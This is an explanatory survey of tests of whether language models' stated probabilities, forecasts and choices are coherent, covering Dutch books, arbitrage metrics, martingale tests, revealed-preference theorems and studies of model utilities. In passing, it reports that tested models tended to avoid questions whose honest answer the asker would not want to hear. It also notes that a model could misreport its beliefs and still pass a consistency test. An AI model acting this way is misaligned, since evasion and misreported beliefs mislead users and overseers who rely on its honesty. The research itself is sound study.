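Suppose a model gives 0.5 to P and 0.6 to not-P. Both tickets together always pay exactly $1 but sell for $1.10, so the bettor sells half of each:

| Bet | Profit if P is true | Profit if P is false |
|---|---|---|
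| Sell half a ticket on P at 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sell half a ticket on not-P at 0.6 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.05 | +0.05 |

No other bets guarantee a larger profit for the same total stake. If the true probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, each ticket would be overpriced by 0.05, so a total stake of 1 could earn at most 0.05 on average. The guaranteed profit cannot be larger than this average.

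The pair 0.45 and 0.55 is also the nearest coherent forecast. The largest guaranteed profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Mathematicians have long known this, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof. If the largest guaranteed profit is 0.05, one could make the model coherent without moving any of its probabilities by more than five percentage points.

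The linear program can find violations that smaller checks miss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a patient takes aspirin, and the same for ibuprofen and naproxen. For each pair of these drugs, it also gives a probability of 1 that the patient takes exactly one. Its answers about any one pair are coherent. But the patient must either take at least two of the three drugs or skip at least two, so at most two of the three "exactly one" statements can be true. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each of these statements takes in $1 and pays out at most 67 cents.

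This complete check takes a lot of computation, because each added statement can double the number of cases. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of statements. A tester can keep the set small or check small groups within it, as the tests of language models below do.

### Paleka's arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's profit by letting prices move instead of capping the stakes. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that adjusts its prices as people bet. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns $\log p' - \log p_0$ if the statement is true and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p_0)$ if it is false. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee under this rule.

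For a negation pair the metric has an exact formula. Let the model give $a$ to P and $b$ to not-P, and let the trader move the prices to $p$ and $1-p$. The trader's total profit is

$$2\log p-\log a-\log(1-b)\quad\text{if P is true}$$

$$2\log(1-p)-\log(1-a)-\log b\quad\text{if P is false}$$

Raising $p$ increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal. Call that common value $V$. Then $p=e^{V/2}\sqrt{a(1-b)}$ and $1-p=e^{V/2}\sqrt{(1-a)b}$. These must add up to 1, which gives

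$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.6$, the bracket is about 0.995 and $V$ is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues based their threshold on this case, so they count a set of answers as a violation if the trader can guarantee a profit of at least 0.01.

### The frequentist metric

No model gives exactly the same probability on every run, so Paleka and colleagues also ask how large a gap noise could explain. They imagine a forecaster with an accurate simulator of the world, who runs it $n$ times and reports how often the event occurs. For an event with true probability $q$, the forecaster's error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. The frequentist metric compares a model's incoherence with the errors that such a forecaster would make. For a negation pair it is

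$$v=\frac{|a+b-1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a)+b(1-b)+0.001}}$$

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues set $n$ to 400 and the confidence level to 99%, so a $v$ above about 0.129 counts as a violation. The 400 sets how strict the test is and isn't estimated from any particular model's noise, so a model noisier than the imaginary forecaster will produce violations through noise alone.

The three measures rank the same errors differently:

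| P | not-P | Sum | Linear program | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The gap in the top row is one tenth of the gap in the middle row, which reduces the linear program's profit tenfold but the arbitrage metric a hundredfold, so the arbitrage metric gives less weight to small errors. It penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. In the bottom row the trader raises the price of not-P from 0.01 to about 0.034, and the trader's reward is logarithmic, so it depends on the ratio between the two prices rather than their difference. The frequentist metric also penalizes these errors more heavily, because a simulator's estimate for a rare event would seldom be off by ten percentage points.

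This is probably better for medical risks, because a 3% risk of death means three times as many deaths as a 1% risk, even though the two differ by only two percentage points. But the linear program's score is easier to explain, and a few extreme answers cannot dominate it.

### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka and colleagues apply both metrics to ten checks. Negation, paraphrase and implication (which they call "consequence") work as described earlier. Three others involve combined or conditional events. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a drug trial succeeds (T), and the probability it gives that regulators approve the drug (A) is 0.9 if the trial succeeds and 0.1 if it fails.

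| Check | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected evidence | $F(A)=F(A\mid T)F(T)+F(A\mid\neg T)(1-F(T))$ | Approval must get 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 |
| Conditional probability | $F(T)F(A\mid T)=F(T\wedge A)$ | Success and approval must get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Conjunction | $\max(F(T)+F(A)-1,\,0)\le F(T\wedge A)\le\min(F(T),F(A))$ | Given 0.6 and 0.58 alone, "both" must get 0.18 to 0.58 |

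The other four checks cover "or", combinations of "and" and "or", and a chain of two conditions. If the condition of a conditional forecast isn't met, the metric cancels the bet on that forecast, and the trader earns nothing from it.

A tester needs several checks because a useless forecaster can pass some of them. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that answers 50% to every question. It passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, but fails the conditional probability check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not the 0.5 it gives for both events happening.

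The pipeline takes base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, recent news articles, and a language model prompted with topics. GPT-4o discards questions that are unclear or don't concern real events. For checks that need two base questions, another prompt scores how relevant the questions are to each other. This filters out unrelated pairs, such as what SpaceX will be worth given that Sri Lanka grows more rice, because a model's answers to those would reveal little about how it handles normal questions. The pipeline scores 2,000 possible combinations for each check and keeps the best 200. GPT-4o then writes the combined questions, including the detailed rules for deciding how each one turned out, and the sets go through the structure check mentioned earlier.

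The published results are now mainly of historical interest. On questions from the forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, reached the 0.01 threshold this often:

| Check | Violations |
|---|---|
| Negation | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 56% |
| Expected evidence | 47% |
| Conditional probability | 41% |
| Implication | 27% |
| Conjunction | 24% |

The rates can't be used to rank the checks by difficulty, because implication and conjunction only require a probability to fall within a range, so careless answers often pass, while the other four checks require an exact equality. The similar rates for negation and paraphrase are more informative. If o1-mini gave inconsistent answers almost as often when only the question's wording changed, then much of its trouble with negation may have been instability rather than a failure to understand "not".

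*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reran the checks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training it to forecast. The average arbitrage profit fell from 0.010 to 0.003 on the implication check but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on the negation check, so improvement on one check does not guarantee improvement on the others. Paleka and colleagues also found that some checks track forecast accuracy much better than others.

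A model with access to news can still violate the basic rules of probability by large margins. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a news search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions used to check coherence. The mean squared error on negation pairs was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.22 between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the typical gap was about 0.47. One plausible cause is that the system researches each question separately, so two related forecasts can rest on different articles. GPT-5.1 is a year old, but its model family is much newer than o1-mini.

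### Fifteen models and the stock market

Checks on real-world forecasts depend on a language model to write the related questions correctly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid this by building the questions from stock returns. They show a model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divide the next day's return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where a large move is at least one standard deviation. Apart from the impossible event and the certain one, these ranges give 14 events, such as "a small rise" or "anything but a large fall". The model forecasts each event in a separate call, and the linear program then tests all 14 answers together.

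One set of answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shows how the program finds a Dutch book. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a smaller fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a smaller fall or a small rise". The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability it gave the combination. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the combination is guaranteed a profit of about 0.011.

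That was an unusually bad case. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was 0.0021, so moving each probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points would, on average, make its answers coherent. Rounding can't explain this, since it can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The 15 models tested included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The worst, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. The models differed much more clearly in coherence than in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. However, Andrews and Sarkar ran most models only once per question, so those profits include any sampling noise.

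Questions that link events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Adding joint events, such as "stock A rises a little and stock B falls a lot", to questions about each stock separately raised the measured profit by 0.0024. Adding events to a test can only raise this profit or leave it unchanged, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. The profit was about 0.001 higher for sets in which the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events than for sets in which they didn't. For events linked across two days, the difference was about 0.002.

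Small changes to the prompt had a larger effect than these links did. Some irrelevant remarks raised the profit roughly tenfold. The two most damaging were a remark that the user felt optimistic about the stock and one that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%". Even mentioning a phone battery at 70%, or having had coffee, had a significant effect. The gut feeling is probably so damaging because the same remark accompanies every question. If it pulls the estimates for both an event and its complement towards 70%, the two add up to more than 1. Some relevant information also raised the profit considerably, such as a news headline about the company or instructions on how to calculate the forecast, but a table counting the past returns in each range lowered it.

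The most effective change was to ask about all 14 events in one call, which reduced the profit to about the level of rounding error. Averaging five separate runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently produce coherent probabilities for these events when asked about them together, but its separate answers are stable and slightly incompatible. A tester who puts all the related questions in one prompt will therefore get a reassuring score that is a poor measure of how coherent the answers are across users who ask one question each.

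Andrews and Sarkar ran the prompt experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. It is therefore unknown whether a less coherent model would react more strongly to changes in the prompt, or whether the models would rank the same under a different prompt. Stock returns are also an easy subject, because a model can count past returns and needs little judgement.

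### Telling incoherence from noise

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models on questions that require judgement, and separated persistent incoherence from the effects of wording. The test uses the law of total probability, the same rule as the expected evidence check. In one type of question, a model reads a news source's track record and judges whether a claim the source reported is true. In separate calls, the model gives the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is careless.

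Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to a source being careful, and assigns a claim probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. These estimates imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 for the claim. If the model gives 0.70 when asked directly, its estimates are incoherent. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that errors near 0 and 1 count for more, as with the arbitrage metric. Here the gap is about 0.42. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

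To separate out the noise, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings. If a model is coherent but unstable, its gap will scatter around zero as the wording changes. If it is incoherent, the gap will stay on one side. Let $\bar r_i$ be the average gap for question $i$ over the three wordings, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between wordings. An average of three still contains a third of that variance, so

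$$(\text{persistent gap})^2=\text{mean of }\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
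| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average, and the test could not tell them apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, so asking several times and averaging would reduce it. Gemini's would largely remain. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly right on most questions and consistently wrong on a few, which is why its persistent gap is larger than its average gap. (The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large errors weigh heavily.)

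All seven models were nearly coherent on synthetic questions that stated every number and required only a calculation. The gaps grew when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several parts, reaching 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200. The average gaps come from only 90 questions, and the models ran at different reasoning settings.

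### Which number counts as the model's probability?

Potash, like Andrews and Sarkar, had models state their probabilities in words or digits. A tester can also read the probability that the model assigns to the token "yes", and the two methods can give different results for the same model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared them on negation pairs with Qwen3.8-27B. The token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to about 0.74 on average, while the stated probabilities added up to about 1.05. This suggests that the model's token probabilities for "yes" are too low and its stated probabilities are slightly too high. The average violation was 0.29 with tokens and 0.12 with stated numbers.

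Which model looks more coherent can also depend on whether a report gives the frequency or the size of the errors. Qwen's stated probabilities missed by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, a model built for structured decisions. But Qwen rated both halves of a pair likely, or both unlikely, 57 times, compared with 32 for Jev.

Dragonevskiy separately tests whether a model's probabilities stay consistent when the question format changes. If a model gives the same claim 0.7 in one format and 0.5 in another, a bettor can profit by buying a bet on the claim at 0.5 and selling it at 0.7. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, probabilities within one format were already close to coherent, but bets across formats and on negations could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. A low incoherence score can also mislead, because a model that answers only 0 or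 1 can satisfy every rule of probability while expressing no uncertainty. In the 7-billion-parameter model Dragonevskiy tested, near-zero incoherence went together with near-total confidence on most questions.

### Beliefs that change over time

The measures so far compare answers to different questions at one moment, but coherence also restricts how a probability may change over time. The martingale property requires a belief's expected future value to equal its present one, because an expected rise would already be a reason to raise the probability now. In the drug example, the model gives approval a probability of 0.58 today. After the trial it will give either 0.9 (with probability 0.6) or 0.1 (with probability 0.4), and the weighted average of these is also 0.58.

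In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this property without giving the model new evidence. They asked a model to answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single reply, so that each answer became part of the input for the next. At each step they read the exact probability of every option from the model's token probabilities. Their drift measure is the distance between the model's distribution for the next answer and its expected distribution several answers later, given the same history. This distance is zero for a coherent model.

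With Llama-3.1-8B, the distribution shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the shift, and fine-tuning reduced it further. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of past answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. They also stress that the property is necessary for rational updating but not sufficient, and their accuracy results support this. On a set of common-sense questions, the belief that the model settled into without the five starting answers was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model was asked once in the normal way. The instruction to keep answering had made the answers worse, so stability alone is a poor reason to trust the later belief over the first one.

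A second version of the test follows a model's belief as it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used another model as a judge to rate how strongly the text favoured a conclusion at each step. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the change in belief, $\Delta b$, from the belief before it:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A score of 0.1 means that the next change in a belief of 0.8 is, on average, 0.05 higher than the next change in a belief of 0.3. Existing leanings therefore grow stronger, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested questions from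 a debate forum. The six models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old.

The judge's errors probably make these scores too low. If the judge overrates the starting belief, the next change will look smaller than it was, which lowers the line's slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using the belief from the previous round as an instrument, a second measurement that predicts the current belief but doesn't share its measurement error.

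The biochemical study also applies a test from economics that compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no event, movement is the squared change in probability and uncertainty is $p(1-p)$. In the drug example, the expected movement is $0.6\times0.32^2+0.4\times0.48^2\approx0.154$. Uncertainty falls from $0.58\times0.42\approx0.244$ to 0.09, also by about 0.154. The two are equal on average for a rational agent. More movement means the agent overreacts or keeps changing its mind without learning anything, and less means it underreacts.

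When the evidence comes from the real world, both tests detect miscalibration as well as incoherence. Suppose a model gives 95% to events that happen 70% of the time. Its probabilities could be coherent at any one moment, but they will tend to fall as news arrives, and an observer who knows this can predict the direction. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model generate all the evidence it later reacts to.

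## How can tests show whether a model's choices fit its stated beliefs and preferences?

A model can state coherent probabilities and still act against them. The probability and the decision usually come from separate calls, and nothing guarantees that one follows from the other. For example, a model might put a patient's risk of heart disease at 5% in one call and recommend treating it in the next. These answers can be consistent, because a doctor may reasonably treat an unlikely disease if missing it would be much worse than treating it needlessly. Choices also depend on preferences, so a tester has to work out whether any combination of beliefs and preferences could explain them. Here, a preference means only a tendency to choose one option over another, whether or not models want anything.

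### Money pumps

The simplest test involves no probabilities. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a model that buys equipment for a clinic prefers monitor A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than a dollar. The clinic owns A, and a trader offers three exchanges:

| Trade | Clinic gives | Clinic gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C |
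| 2 | C and $1 | B |
| 3 | B and $1 | A |

The model accepts each trade because it prefers what it gets. The clinic ends up with the monitor it started with and $3 less, and the trader can begin again. This is a money pump, which exploits incoherent preferences much as a Dutch book exploits incoherent probabilities. A person would probably notice after a round or two and stop, but a model that handles each trade in a new conversation has no record of the earlier ones, so it could go on losing money.

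### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Purchases reveal more than simple choices do, because a buyer who picks one bundle of goods passes up everything else that the same money could have bought. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Suppose a model has $10 a week to spend on boxes of gloves and masks, and the prices change between weeks:

| | Gloves | Masks | Model buys | Cost of the other week's bundle |
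|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 gloves, 4 masks | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 gloves, 2 masks | $8 |

In week 1 the model could have bought the week 2 bundle for $8 and spent the other $2 on more gloves. If more is better, its choice shows that it prefers the week 1 bundle. By the same reasoning, its choice in week 2 shows that it prefers the week 2 bundle, so no fixed preference explains both purchases. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle when it costs $8 and sell it to the model when it costs $10, for a profit of $4 every two weeks.

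The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a buyer's purchases show, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that it prefers bundle X to bundle Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when the buyer chose Y. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy this rule if and only if some utility function explains them. A utility function gives each bundle a number, and it explains the purchases if the buyer always picked the affordable bundle with the highest number.

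A computer can check this without searching through every possible function. Let $x_t$ be the bundle bought at prices $p_t$, so that $p_t\cdot x_s$ is what bundle $s$ would have cost at those prices. A suitable utility function exists if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ (the utility of each bundle) and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ (the value of an extra dollar) such that, for every pair of purchases,

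$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\,(p_t\cdot x_s-p_t\cdot x_t)$$

In the example, the two conditions are $u_2-u_1\le-2\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le-2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how far purchases depart from the axiom. To calculate it, a tester multiplies every budget by the same factor $e$ and counts a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the reduced budget would have covered the rejected bundle. The index is the largest $e$ at which the violations disappear. Here the rejected bundle cost $8 of the $10 budget both times, so the index is 0.8. People often take this to mean that the buyer wasted up to 20% of its budget, but Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised the common interpretations of the index.

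The index can also equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem almost surely. Another solution is to measure the trader's profit, which is positive exactly when the purchases break the axiom. But that measure can jump when the purchases change only slightly, which makes it less useful for training.

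According to Andrews, an early study by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in four areas, including risk and food, and its average index was above 0.997 in each, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments. But each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to fail. For example, if everything the model can afford in week 1 costs less than its whole budget in week 2, no pair of purchases in those weeks can break the axiom. Testers can easily use more goods and budgets with a model than with a person, who would get tired.

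### Testing beliefs and preferences together

Afriat's theorem covers choices whose results are certain. In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for choices under uncertainty. A model divides a budget among tickets, each of which pays $1 if a particular outcome occurs, and repeats this at different prices. It passes if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money can be found under which every purchase maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more when the model has more money.

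Suppose the tickets concern whether a drug trial succeeds:

| | "Success" ticket | "Failure" ticket | Budget | Model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | 60¢ | 40¢ | $10 | 12 success, 7 failure |
| Offer 2 | 40¢ | 60¢ | $20 | 14 success, 24 failure |

In the first offer, the model buys more success tickets even though they cost more, which makes sense only if it assigns success a probability of at least 60%. In the second, it buys more failure tickets even though those cost more, which makes sense only if it assigns success a probability of at most 40%. No single probability fits both purchases. Afriat's test would miss this inconsistency because the second bundle would have cost $18 in the first offer, and the model had only $10.

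The general test compares larger payoffs with smaller ones, balancing the comparisons so that each outcome and each offer appears equally often on both sides. The unknown probabilities and value of money then cancel out, leaving a condition the tester can check from the prices. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no published results from tests of this kind on language models.

Andrews recommends these tests because the theorems behind them hold in both directions. If a model passes the Echenique–Saito test, some combination of beliefs and preferences would have led to the purchases it made, so no further analysis of those purchases can show that it was irrational by that standard. De Finetti's theorem gives the same guarantee for probabilities alone. A hand-picked list of checks gives no such guarantee, because it might omit one that the model would fail. The guarantee covers only the answers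 already collected, so a model that passes on fifty budgets could still fail on the next one. Passing also doesn't rule out false beliefs or bad goals.

### Do stated probabilities explain a model's diagnoses?

The Echenique–Saito test infers beliefs from choices, without using the model's stated beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They used four diagnosis tasks with 200 patients each. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real records, and the fever and infant colic cases came from probability models built by a pediatrics expert.

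In one call, Yamin and colleagues asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate call, they asked whether it could make a diagnosis and what it would decide if it had to. The answers gave three possible actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The researchers knew the right answer for each patient but did not give it to the model. They also made no assumption about how the model weighed a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

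Even without that assumption, two conditions must hold if the stated probabilities are the beliefs behind the decisions. First, the decision must reveal nothing about the patient's true condition beyond what the stated probability reveals. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 20 of them and rules it out in 80. If 15 of the 20 have the disease but only 15 of the 80 do, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its probabilities.

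The other condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. The tester doesn't know these values, so a linear program searches for any set that fits the choices. A model that diagnosed the disease at a stated risk of 20%, ruled it out at 40%, deferred at 60% and diagnosed it again at 80% would fail, because no set of values would fit these choices.

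Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when some roughly rational decision-maker with the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. "Roughly rational" is a generous standard that allows for random slips and a tendency to stick to a default policy. One condition alone isn't enough. For example, a model that picked both its probabilities and its diagnoses at random would meet the first. Meeting both doesn't prove that the model holds the beliefs it states, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

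All four models failed the first condition on every task. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together:

| Model | Average fall in squared error when the decision is added | Tasks on which choices clearly tracked stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
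| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For every model except Llama, the stated probability contained most of the information that the decision revealed. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction in error from adding the decision was not clearly different from zero. The reduction also varied by task, averaging 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever. Only Llama on fever clearly failed the second condition. In the other cases, the choices were compatible with a weaker version of it.

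A model can fail the first condition without hiding anything. For example, it will fail if it rounds both 27% and 33% to "30%" but its decisions depend on the difference. Noise between calls has the same effect. Either way, a doctor who relies on the stated number is missing some information.

Yamin and colleagues also used a version of the expected evidence check to test whether the stated probabilities were coherent with each other. No model was consistently best, and models whose decisions fitted their probabilities well did not necessarily do well on this check. A tester therefore needs to measure coherence among probabilities separately from agreement between probabilities and decisions.

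Knowing which beliefs and preferences explain a decision can also help correct it. A medical assistant that fails to ask follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give too much weight to not bothering the patient. More accurate probabilities would fix only the first problem. A follow-up by the same group, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), combines a model's stated beliefs with an estimate of its utility function to work out how much of the harm from its decisions comes from its beliefs and how much from its preferences.

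### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

In 2025 researchers reported that language models have coherent preferences across a wide range of subjects, and that larger models have more coherent ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they preferred, with each pair shown in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

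$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of 50% and a gap of one standard deviation into 84%.

This function predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible ways to choose between the outcomes in three pairs are cycles. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

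These were stated preferences, so the answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 900 pairs of questions each, most of them real questions from Quora, and made the models answer the question they picked from each pair. More capable models again produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency.

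Some of this trend may come from weaker models that tend to pick whichever option comes first (or second). Because Wang and colleagues randomised the order, this habit makes choices look random and creates cycles. When they excluded the six models with the strongest habit, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, excluding such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model whose choice depends on the order is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but it means the trend may have more to do with careful reading than with developing stable values.

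The experiment also found consistent preferences that users might not want. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim that these preferences are coherent. They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers B to the improved version instead, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers the improved version to A and A to B.

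They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions from worst to best, such as a recession that becomes steadily milder. A language model wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and a second language model checked the order, which left 100 of the original 146. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times. As the versions improve, the model should choose them at least as often against the same alternative. The score is the share of the 3,000 sequences in which the frequency never falls:

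| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The models recognised the better of two versions from the same ladder with an average accuracy of 97% when they saw them side by side, so a failure to see which version was better can't be the main explanation for the low scores. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably but made GLM-4.5 worse. Larger models did not consistently do better, since the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

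The score is very strict, because one answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail. On average, a curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation in the models' choices, so most of the dips were small compared with the overall pattern. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model also allows such dips. If A usually beats B, an improved A with a slightly higher average utility but a much larger spread will beat B less often than the original A does.

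In another respect, the score is too lenient, because it counts a flat sequence as a pass. A model that always chose the ladder's outcome, however bad it became, would score 100%. Flat sequences are sometimes correct, because some alternatives are better or worse than every version on the ladder. But Opus 4.6's sequences were unusually flat. With reasoning on, its choices showed a clear trend in only 58% of them, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from responding less to the differences between versions.

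The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can rank very different outcomes consistently and still make mistakes when one outcome is only slightly better than another. The fall in obvious cycles is fairly well supported, at least for stated preferences. The evidence that finer coherence does not improve with size comes mostly from three GPT-5.4 models, and Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that training small models on the outputs of larger ones makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Still, their results are a good reason not to rely on a fitted utility function to predict what a model will choose in a new situation.

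### Expected utility and emotional prompts

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over gambles follow this rule if they satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options, even if it is indifferent between them |
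| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C |
| Continuity | If B is between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better |

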